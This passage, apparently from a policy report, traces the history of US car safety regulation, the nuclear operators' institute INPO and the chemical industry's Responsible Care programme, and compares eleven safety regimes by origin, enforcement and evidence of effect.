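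The new safety agency issued 20 standards on the day of the deadline, drawing heavily on the two main sets that already existed. One came from the Society of Automotive Engineers. The other came from the General Services Administration, which buys the government's cars and was required by a 1964 law to set safety standards for them, starting with the 1967 models. The new agency's rule on door locks, for example, adopted industry standards that manufacturers had generally followed since the early 1960s.

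No one seems to have counted how much of the text the agency copied, but Mashaw and Harfst give figures for the equipment. NHTSA has identified 18 passenger-car technologies that saved lives and were associated with its standards. Manufacturers had introduced all 18 before the relevant standard took effect, and 14 were already in at least half of new cars.

Some of the early adoption that makes the regulator look almost unnecessary in these figures was a response to government. General Motors put steering columns that collapse in a crash into its 1967 models, the first to which the government's purchasing standards applied and the last before the federal rules took effect in January 1968. The figures count a device as voluntary even if a company fitted it just before a rule required it.

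Manufacturers pay for the equipment and their own tests, and the government pays for its checks. In September 1969 four agency employees watched a contractor crash a Fiat coupe in Los Angeles, according to T2M's *Maintaining Safety Through Regulatory Enforcement*. The car badly failed the standard that limits how far the steering column may move towards the driver. After a year's investigation, Fiat recalled thousands of cars.

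### The long fight over airbags

Most new cars had lap belts by the late 1960s, but few people wore them. The agency therefore decided to require "passive restraints", which protect people without their having to do anything. The leading candidate was the airbag. In 1972 a federal appeals court blocked the rule because the agency had not specified its crash test objectively enough.

The court still let manufacturers comply by fitting an ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Ford had championed the interlock, and the agency had allowed it only after Ford's leaders met President Richard Nixon. Manufacturers fitted it to 1974 models, and drivers hated it. Safety advocates thought it might save ten thousand lives a year, but in 1974 Congress banned both the interlock and any belt warning buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

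In 1977 President Jimmy Carter's administration again ordered passive restraints, starting with the 1982 models. Manufacturers could choose between airbags and automatic belts, which wrap around the passenger when the door closes. Most planned to use automatic belts that could be unbuckled like ordinary ones. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan's administration cancelled the rule, arguing that people would unbuckle the belts.

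State Farm, a large car insurer, sued. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court ruled that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily. If detachable belts would not work, the obvious alternative was to require airbags, and the agency had not explained why it had rejected that option. The Court remarked that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag.

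In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, issued a compromise rule. It would phase in passive restraints from 1986 unless, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the population had passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. Car makers lobbied for such laws to escape the rule. Safety groups lobbied for them too, but in forms that would not count towards the two-thirds. Many states passed laws, and the federal rule also survived. Belt use rose from about 14 percent in 1983 to nearly 80 percent two decades later.

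Ford chose to comply by installing airbags. Newspapers began to report on drivers who had walked away from serious crashes, and companies competed to offer more airbags. A 1991 law required airbags in the front seats of all new cars from the 1998 model year.

By then the early air bags were killing children and small adults in otherwise survivable crashes, dozens in all. The bags inflated with great force because the test required them to protect an average-sized man who was not wearing a belt. NHTSA let manufacturers reduce the force in 1997.

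### From rules to recalls

The airbag rule was one of many that NHTSA lost in court. The agency won only four of the ten cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. Mashaw and Harfst, in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), argued that these defeats, more than pressure from the industry, turned NHTSA away from rules and towards recalls, in which a company must repair cars already sold. If they are right, the shift was not regulatory capture in the usual sense.

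Rules and recalls required different evidence. A rule meant to force new technology on the industry needed proof that the technology worked on real roads, which was hard to gather before anyone had sold it. For a recall, NHTSA only had to show that a safety-related part had failed in more than a trivial number of cars. It did not have to explain the failures or show that anyone had been injured. Congress strengthened the recall power in 1974, in the same law that banned the interlock.

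NHTSA reported in 2004 that no major new safety standard had taken effect for cars between 1974 and 1986. A court defeat could delay a rule for decades. In 1971 NHTSA wanted heavy trucks to stop from 60 miles per hour in about 245 feet, but a court struck down the standard in 1978. NHTSA did not set a similar limit, about 250 feet for most truck tractors, until 2009. By then the industry could meet it with existing brakes.

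Companies recalled 162 million vehicles and pieces of equipment for safety defects from 1966 to 1985, and 641 million in the next thirty years. Nobody has shown that this growth in recalls made much difference to safety. In a federal survey published in 2008, the condition of the vehicle accounted for only 2.4 percent of crashes, including those caused by worn tires and neglected brakes. One econometric study found that a recall cut accidents in the affected model by about 10 percent, which would be worthwhile for those cars but barely change the national total.

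McDonald's *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public* (Cato Institute, 2009) uses similar figures to dismiss the idea that cars are dangerous as a myth dating from Nader's day. The figures are a good argument against relying on recalls, but they have little bearing on safety standards, because a collapsing steering column protects a driver no matter who caused the crash.

Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, disputes the claim that NHTSA abandoned rules. He told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the agency had kept issuing many rules and that recalls had not risen after its court defeats. He accepted that the average fell from 49 final rule documents a year in its first decade to 19 in its second. Mashaw and Harfst reply that the number of documents is a poor measure because most later rules had no measurable effect on cars' cost, weight or safety. Rule-making revived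 after 2002, but mostly to require equipment that manufacturers were already installing.

### Crash ratings

NHTSA also began publishing crash-test results in 1979 and later turned them into ratings of one to five stars. A car that scores badly is still legal, so the pressure on its maker to improve it comes from buyers.

Insurers run their own tests through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which they founded in 1959. William Haddon, the doctor who had led the federal agency in its first years, took over IIHS in 1969 and made it a research body. Like the fire insurers who paid to test electrical goods, car insurers pay claims when the product fails. IIHS can add a test without proving to a court that it is practicable. In 1995 it began crashing one side of a car's front into a barrier at 40 miles per hour. IIHS has found that drivers of cars with the top rating in this test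 are 46 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the lowest rating, although some of that gap may come from differences between the people who buy the two kinds of car.

Ratings also encourage companies to design for the test. In 2012 IIHS introduced a harder crash test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits the barrier. Only three of the first 11 cars scored well, and manufacturers quickly strengthened their designs. Four years later IIHS ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had done well on the driver's side, and only one got the top rating.

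The government's ratings change more slowly. NHTSA planned to add blind-spot warnings, lane-keeping and pedestrian braking to them starting with 2026 models. According to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025), the agency delayed the change by a year after a group representing most car makers complained that it had not published its pedestrian test procedures.

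### The automatic braking pledge

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In September 2015 NHTSA and IIHS challenged the industry to make it standard. The following March, IIHS (2016) announced that 20 companies with more than 99 percent of the American market had agreed to fit it to virtually all cars and light trucks by September 2022, and to heavier pickups and vans by 2025. NHTSA estimated that the agreement would make the system standard three years sooner than a regulation could.

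All 20 companies met the first deadline, fitting automatic braking to more than 95 percent of the light vehicles they built in the year to August 2023, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Reports Vehicle Manufacturers Fulfilled Autonomous Braking Pledge* (2024). Progress on heavier vehicles was uneven. Ford had equipped 78 percent of them and General Motors 6 percent, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles*.

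Few voluntary pledges have such a clear record. It had named companies, a date, a test that outsiders had designed, and yearly public reports. It also asked for a technology that was already on sale, and set a low bar for it. In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to write a binding rule, and NHTSA issued one in May 2024. The two differ a good deal:

| | 2016 pledge | 2024 federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped or slower car ahead | Cut speed by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid the collision completely at up to 62 mph |
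| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect them in daylight and darkness, and brake at up to 45 mph |
| Deadline | September 2022 for most vehicles | September 2029 for most manufacturers |
| If a company falls short | Bad publicity | Recalls and fines |

NHTSA estimated that the automatic emergency braking rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a law firm's history of the rule. The industry asked for changes, and in November 2024 NHTSA corrected a mistake in one pedestrian test and clarified the warning signals, but refused the other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main car makers' association, called the decision "disastrous",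 and in January 2025 the association asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court put the case on hold the next month while President Donald Trump's new administration reconsidered.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to September 2031. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that the agency's tests of 2025 models suggested current systems cannot reliably avoid a collision at high speed or in poor light. NHTSA is also asking for evidence on whether the requirements are practicable and how often the brakes engage unnecessarily. The public can comment into 2027, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA makes a final decision.

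Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because the 2024 rule gave the industry more than five years to comply, and nearly three remained. The group, an alliance of consumer, medical, police and insurance organisations, also finds it odd that the Department of Transportation is delaying the rule while speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

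NHTSA's finding may mean that the rule asks for too much too soon, or that ten years after the pledge, companies still have too little reason to go beyond it. The first is a real concern, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. NHTSA also has fewer people to settle the question. Its staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, and at the last public count it had 19 rules ordered by Congress still pending, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026).

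### How many lives the technology saved

NHTSA's main estimate, published in 2015, is that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Kahane, the statistician who produced the estimate, illustrates the method in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* with 1,000 drivers who die in frontal crashes in cars with 1960 equipment.

| Equipment added | Reduction in deaths | Deaths remaining |
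|---|---|---|
| None | | 1,000 |
| Collapsing steering column | 12.1 percent | 879 |
| Lap and shoulder belt, worn | 42 percent | 510 |
| Frontal airbag | 25.3 percent | 381 |

The actual calculation works backwards from the 381 deaths that police recorded, removing the newest device first to estimate how many people would have died without it. The reduction in deaths from each device comes from crash data, usually from comparisons of cars built just before and just after a model received the device. Adding the results for every type of crash and every year gives the total.

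Seat belts account for 329,715 of the lives saved, more than half. Collapsing steering columns come next with 79,989. Stronger door locks saved about 42,000, almost as many as frontal airbags, which the government, the industry and the courts argued over for two decades.

Kahane calls the total hypothetical. It assumes people would have driven the same distances in the same way without the equipment. He accepts that if deaths had kept climbing, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, which would have prevented some of those deaths.

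The figure also measures the effect of the technology rather than the law, and some of the equipment would have spread without any rule. Mashaw and Harfst point out that, by NHTSA's own figures, nearly three-quarters of the fall in the death rate for people in cars and light trucks would have happened without any of the technologies, because of better roads, better medical care, less drunk driving and other changes. The rate fell from 4.57 deaths per 100 million miles in 1966 to 0.82 in 2012. Without the technologies, the 2012 rate would have been a little under 2, so the equipment more than halved the rate for that year.

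*Curbing the Regulatory State*, a Law & Liberty opinion piece, reports that deaths per mile fell by 3.5 percent a year both before and after NHTSA was created, and suggests that the agency made little difference. The trend was steady, but it doesn't show that the rate would have kept falling as fast without NHTSA. Early gains came from changes such as paving roads, which a country does only once. By NHTSA's figures, factors other than vehicle technology would have lowered the rate by only about 2 percent a year after 1966. The disagreement is over whether the rate would have fallen by 2 percent a year or by 3.5 without NHTSA, and the record before 1966 cannot settle it.

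### Peltzman, Evans and the driver

Sam Peltzman's 1975 study found no benefit from the new equipment. It used data from 1947 to 1965 to predict the death rate without the equipment. Engineering studies had implied that this rate would be 20 percent higher than the actual one. Peltzman argued that protected drivers took more risks, citing fewer deaths inside cars but more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

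Leon Robertson, a researcher who had worked at IIHS, objected that national totals mix old cars with new ones and include motorcycles, which the rules did not make safer. When he compared cars by model year, he found that those built under the standards had lower occupant death rates and did not kill more pedestrians. John Graham and Steven Garber reworked Peltzman's data in 1984 and found that the result depended heavily on the form of his equation. Using a different but equally reasonable form, they estimated that the standards had saved thousands of lives a year.

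In 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested the idea more directly, using belt use in each state, and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. Belts saved lives, though considerably fewer than NHTSA had estimated. Some drivers may take more risks when they feel protected, but the later evidence suggests that the effect is far too small to cancel the benefit.

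Leonard Evans, a physicist who spent more than thirty years in General Motors' research laboratories, accepted that safer cars save lives. But he argued that American policy had focused on vehicles more than drivers, and that the United States had fallen behind other rich countries in reducing road deaths as a result. Between 1979 and 2002 deaths fell by 16 percent in the United States, 46 percent in Britain and about 50 percent in Canada and Australia. He calculated that about 200,000 fewer Americans would have died over the period if the United States had kept pace with those countries. He blamed Nader and the lawyers who sued car makers for directing attention to the car.

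Evans's former employer had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but his figures are hard to dismiss. Drivers in those countries had broadly similar cars, and Canada's vehicle standards closely followed the American ones, so the difference probably came from traffic laws, policing and roads. The focus on vehicles may not have caused the neglect of drivers, though, because the states control traffic law and NHTSA could not have passed a belt law or lowered a speed limit on its own.

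Evans's argument is most convincing on seat belts. Victoria, Australia, required people to wear them in 1970, but no American state did so until New York in 1984. In between, federal regulators mostly pursued devices to protect people who did not buckle up. Kahane's yearly figures give an idea of how many lives earlier belt laws might have saved. Vehicle technology saved about 4,000 lives a year from 1978 to 1983, and more than 11,000 in 1988, after many states had passed belt laws.

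## Nuclear power and chemicals: two industries that policed themselves after a disaster

The car makers' braking pledge covered one piece of equipment, but American nuclear utilities and chemical makers set up permanent programmes to police how their members ran whole plants. In each industry, one company's accident had damaged the reputation of the others. Most accounts describe the nuclear programme as a success, but the best-known study of the chemical programme found that its members improved no faster than other firms.

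### How the nuclear institute inspects its members

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident badly frightened the public. President Jimmy Carter's commission on the accident wanted stricter federal rules and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". In December 1979, two months after the commission's report, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

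Until then each utility had largely kept to itself. Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study of INPO, that they began to cooperate because another meltdown at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them. A well-run utility therefore had reason to worry about a badly run one in another state.

The fullest description of INPO's methods comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At that time 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were experts from other companies who joined for one inspection.

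An inspection took five or six weeks, two of them on site. The team first studied data from the plant, then watched people at work, including operators handling simulated emergencies. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to aim only for compliance. It shared useful lessons with the whole industry after removing the plant's name.

Each site received a grade from 1 (best) to 5. About 40 percent got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. Once a year INPO's president read out every site's grade to the utilities' chief executives in a closed room. The head of a company whose site got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, and a former executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

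The grades also affected what utilities paid for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the industry owns jointly, covers damage to the plants and charges less for those with good grades. It requires its customers to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever tried to leave.

INPO's budget was $99 million in 2010, and utilities contributed according to how many reactors they owned. INPO matched industry salaries, so its 400 or so employees could be as expert as the people they inspected. It kept its assessments from the public but met the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, four times a year and told the agency about serious problems at particular plants.

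### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was INPO's hardest early case. The oil spill commission writes that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant in 1987. INPO gave a less flattering account in a confidential letter that its president, Zack Pate, sent to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board in January 1988. Austin (1988), an executive at the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

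In December 1984, INPO's inspectors had found that the plant's performance was declining. They returned a year later, ahead of schedule, and gave it a 5, the lowest grade. Pate told the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low". He found the company's managers defensive, and in April 1986 he went to Philadelphia to see the two top executives privately. That autumn the grade rose to a 4.

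The NRC also criticised the company's management in a 1986 review. Its chairman met the chief executive privately that November, but the plant kept running.

Late in 1986 the company hired six General Electric engineers to make the operators more professional. The engineers saw operators asleep on duty and told the managers, without result, so they told the NRC. The agency confirmed the reports and ordered both reactors to shut down on March 31, 1987. It told a congressional hearing that the behaviour was pervasive and that supervisors had known about it (NRC 1988). Witnesses told the company's own investigators about video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one recalled a time when everyone in the room was asleep.

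INPO had more influence after the shutdown. At the company's request, it formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on recovery, but the company sent its restart plan to the NRC without a proper review by the panel. In September 1987 INPO inspected the plant again and again rated it 5. Pate wrote to the company that the operators' conduct was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but he blamed head office. Operators and plant managers had lost their posts, while nobody at headquarters seemed to have faced any consequences. He asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

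Several top executives eventually lost their jobs. The company replaced the control room's high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989, and the shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

Peer pressure alone did not fix Peach Bottom. INPO had given the plant its worst grade 15 months before the shutdown, but had no legal power to close it. The insurer's 1984 arrangement to receive INPO's reports had not forced a change either. The company gave way only after the regulator had stopped it from selling power and INPO's criticism could affect how soon the plant restarted. By 2010, according to the oil spill commission, a grade of 5, the worst, was enough to trigger a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

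The regulator's threat of a shutdown was also less certain than this case suggests. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the NRC had shut down only five operating plants in 25 years and had let others with similar problems stay open.

### How much safer the plants became

Rees considers INPO's self-regulation a surprising success, and the industry's record supports that view. No American plant has had another meltdown. The oil spill commission reports that over 30 years the industry greatly reduced automatic emergency shutdowns, which happen when a plant's safety systems detect a problem, and cut its collective rate of radiation accidents to a sixth of its 1980s level.

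It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators and engineers gained experience. Every nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so there is no outside group to compare them with. The absence of meltdowns is weak evidence, because there had been very few before 1979.

INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over several years, during which both INPO and the NRC inspected the plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused both bodies of inspecting some plants without enough scepticism, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Outsiders cannot check how INPO judges plants because its grades are secret. INPO's defenders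 can reply that staff talk more openly to inspectors who will not publish what they hear, which is also why pilots report their mistakes to NASA.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A Union Carbide plant in West Virginia also had a leak soon afterwards. Polls showed that Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990.

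Canadian chemical makers launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985. The US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), adopted it in 1988, and its members ratified it the following year. The association made participation a condition of membership. It hoped the programme would regain public trust and prevent stricter laws.

The programme had ten principles and six codes. The codes listed more than 100 management practices, covering emergencies and relations with neighbours, pollution, the safety of chemical processes, workers' health, transport, and customers' use of products. They told companies what to organise but not what results to achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes" without giving an amount. According to King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), a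 company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the form. The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but it never had, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

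The codes also required companies to answer the public's questions. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, telephoned 192 plants owned by members and asked nine questions about their policies. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58 percent responded and that 17 percent of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. In 1996 the association began to have people from member companies review one another's management, but these reviews did not check whether plants were obeying the law. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

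### King and Lenox's test

Andrew King and Michael Lenox asked whether members of Responsible Care had cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Their data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. About 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

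King and Lenox weighted each chemical's emissions by how small a spill the government requires companies to report. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit that year. A plant that emitted more than this had a poor score, and a firm improved if its plants' average score got better from one year to the next.

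The firms that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than the rest. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant in the simpler version of the test but not in the stricter one, which compares each firm with its own record, so its estimate of the effect of membership rests only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme did not help than that it made things worse.

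They also compared how fast members and non-members improved before and after 1990. The yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members but only about 2 for members. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so the association could have pointed to a large fall in its members' pollution that had little to do with its codes. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the fall came mainly from public pressure and more efficient production.

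King and Lenox argue that Responsible Care gave poor performers a "smoke screen". Membership made firms look alike to outsiders, so a dirty company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it required.

The study's equations account for less than a tenth of the variation in how fast firms improved. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The study also measured only emissions, although several of the codes dealt with accidents.

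### Later studies and outside certification

Firms choose whether to join, so members may differ from other companies in ways that affect pollution. Two later studies tried to correct for this by using factors that influence whether a firm joins but should not directly affect the outcome at its plants. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

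The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by 69 percent, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimated benefit shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Its size is therefore very uncertain, but both methods showed some benefit.

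Both results can be right. An explosion destroys the company's own property and makes the news, while routine emissions cost the company little. If a programme has no inspectors or penalties, firms will probably follow the parts they would have reason to follow anyway.

Responsible Care may also have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), found that one firm's accident did more harm to other chemical firms after a major industry crisis, and that this harm fell after the programme began. This protection benefited members but also gave them less reason to press one another for real improvement.

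By 2002 the programme was losing support. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that government rules covered 75 percent of its original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988. The association voted in 2002 to require certification. From 2005 independent auditors had to visit each member's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and companies had to renew the certificate every three years. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly contributed to changing the programme.

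Critics had asked for outside certification, but the evidence so far is disappointing. In the published version of their study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018), Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. In their earlier version they suggested that members had already made the safety improvements that served their own interests, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

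The auditors' task may explain the results better. They certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress, so it could pass with modest goals. INPO's inspectors judged how well people ran the plant.

### What separated the two programmes

| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | All 26 utilities with reactors (2010) | About 160 of some 1,500 chemical firms (1996) |
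| Who set the standards | A separate institute, under a board of utility executives | The industry's trade association |
| Who checked | Teams of about 20 experts, every two years | The companies themselves, with peer reviews from 1996 |
| Who learned the results | Utility chiefs, site managers and the insurer | Mainly the association |
| What a laggard risked | Embarrassment, higher premiums, a report to the regulator | Pressure at meetings, and expulsion in theory |
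| Who paid | Utilities, by number of reactors | Member companies |

In both industries, one company's accident could hurt all the others, but this tied the utilities together more closely. A utility could not escape the consequences of another meltdown through better advertising. King and Lenox point out that for chemical makers the risk was to the industry's reputation, and an association can influence public perception without reducing pollution.

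The fewer firms an industry has, the more each one gains from helping the others. Suppose a company can spend $1 million on safety and save its industry $20 million in expected losses, shared equally among the firms. In an industry of 10 firms, its share of the savings is $2 million, so it will spend the money. In an industry of 200, its share is $100,000, so it will wait for someone else to pay. Very large companies such as DuPont had enough at stake to act anyway, but most chemical firms did not. Utilities also competed less with one another because governments regulated their business, so they had little to lose by sharing what they knew.

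Expert inspectors were necessary but expensive. INPO could find problems because its teams included people who ran similar reactors, and the American industry used only a few reactor designs. Chemical plants, by contrast, make thousands of different products, and a team from a rival firm might learn trade secrets.

The oil spill commission believed that Responsible Care succeeded more because executives pressed laggards at industry meetings than because of the threat of expulsion. King and Lenox's results suggest that this pressure was too weak. Peer pressure worked better at INPO, where executives saw the grades from independent inspections and laggards knew that the insurer could see them too.

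Finally, the NRC backed up the utilities' self-policing. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Federal regulators also oversaw chemical makers, but the makers' association did not tell them which members fell short. The way American electric utilities handled coal ash, the toxic waste from burning coal, shows how much a regulator's backing matters. The utilities offered a voluntary plan without the strict mutual inspection they had accepted for their reactors, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating the ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it.

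These conditions were all present in nuclear power, so comparing two industries cannot show which of them mattered most. The chemical industry's later experience suggests that adding outside checks alone is not enough. Simpson and colleagues recommend nuclear power's example to AI companies, but it is an unusually favourable case.

The oil spill commission faced the same problem after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. It noted that oil companies were more numerous and varied than nuclear utilities, worked at changing sites, and feared both antitrust suits and the loss of technical secrets. It still recommended a safety institute like INPO, provided that the institute was kept separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which was the industry's main lobbying group and also wrote its technical standards. Industry officials had told the commission that those standards increasingly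 reflected the "lowest common denominator". In 2011 the industry created the Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute.

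## The cases side by side: which origins lasted and worked

The eleven American safety regimes described so far compare as follows.

| Regime | First rules written by | What forced adoption | Enforcer | Who pays | Years from known hazard to binding rule | Evidence that harm fell | Still in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical wiring | Fire insurers | Fire losses, then conflicting codes | Insurers, then local inspectors | Manufacturers and building owners | About 1, for insured buildings only | Weak | Yes |
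| River boilers | Congress | Steamboat disasters | Federal inspectors | Owners, then taxpayers | 14 to a weak law, 28 to an effective one | Good for the 1852 Act | Yes, under the Coast Guard |
| Land boilers | Insurers, then engineers | A factory explosion | Insurers and state inspectors | Boiler owners | 55 to a state code | Unclear | Yes |
| Civil aviation | Insurers' laboratory, then federal officials | Lobbying by the industry | Federal inspectors and company engineers | Taxpayers and manufacturers | 5 | Fair for later programmes | Yes |
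| Meat inspection | Congress, for exporters | Foreign bans, then a novel | Federal inspectors in plants | Taxpayers | 12 for exports, 27 for most other meat | No reliable figures | Yes |
| Food and drug labels (1906) | Congress, with government chemists | Press and women's groups | Federal chemists, through the courts | Taxpayers | 19 | Little for medicines | Replaced in 1938 |
| Drug approval | Doctors' association, then Congress | Two drug disasters | FDA | Companies and taxpayers | 33 for safety, 57 for efficacy | Good on thalidomide, disputed overall | Yes |
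| Hazard control in meat plants | Pillsbury, NASA and the Army | An outbreak | Federal inspectors | Plants and taxpayers | 14 | Good for *E. coli*, little for *Salmonella* | Yes |
| Car safety | Engineers and government buyers | Nader and the General Motors scandal | NHTSA | Manufacturers | About 15 | Strong for the equipment, disputed for the law | Yes |
| Nuclear operators' institute | Utilities | A reactor accident | Peers, insurer and regulator | Utilities | Under 1 after the accident | Plants improved, cause unclear | Yes |
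| Responsible Care | Chemical makers' association | The Bhopal gas leak | Companies, then auditors | Member companies | 4 after Bhopal, never a law | None for emissions, some for accidents | Yes |

The waiting times depend on when a hazard counts as known. Most start from an early public warning, such as the Aetna explosion of 1824 or the first hamburger outbreaks of *E. coli* O157:H7 in 1982. The wait for drugs starts in 1905, when the doctors' association began judging medicines, and the nuclear and chemical waits start with the accidents. Other starting points would be reasonable and could change several of the waiting times by a decade.

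### Enforcement mattered more than authorship

Insurers, engineers, doctors or companies wrote the first rules in eight of the eleven cases. In six of those, governments later gave these rules legal force or replaced them with their own. Only the nuclear and chemical programmes stayed private, and a federal regulator backed the nuclear one.

The evidence of success is better for rules that let an outsider stop a product without first proving in court that it had hurt someone. After 1852, inspectors could refuse a steamboat whose boiler failed a pressure test. The FDA could withhold approval of thalidomide, and a shipment of ground beef that tests positive for *E. coli* O157:H7 is illegal to sell. Results were poor where nobody had that power. The 1838 steamboat law prescribed no test, officials had to prove fraud against medicine sellers after 1912, and Responsible Care had no outside inspectors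 for its first 16 years or so.

Meat inspection and wiring don't fit this pattern neatly. Inspectors could reject a bad carcass or bad wiring, but nobody has good figures on illness or fires before the rules. People counted boiler explosions and road deaths much more carefully, so part of the pattern may reflect which harms were well recorded.

In the eight cases where the wait is measured to a statute or government rule, the median was 17 years, with the earlier river law, the 1906 meat law and the 1938 drug law as the endpoints for those cases. Industry support did not reliably shorten the wait. Aviation executives got their law in five years, but boiler makers lobbied for a decade without getting one. Private rules could start within months, but at first they covered only those who had bought insurance or joined an association.

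The table cannot show why some regimes last, because ten of the eleven still exist and Congress replaced the other with a stronger law.

### Three common claims

Six of the eleven regimes closely followed a disaster: both boiler regimes, drug approval, hazard control in meat plants, and the two self-policing programmes. Electrical wiring is the clearest exception. Insurers wrote rules within two years of Edison's demonstration because ordinary fires were costing them money. Car safety is another exception, since the deaths were spread over thousands of separate crashes. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) adds the Acid Rain Program of 1990, which Congress created to cut power plants' pollution without a preceding crisis. Disasters seem to matter most when a legislature has to overcome organised opposition, and even then a scandal can have the same effect.

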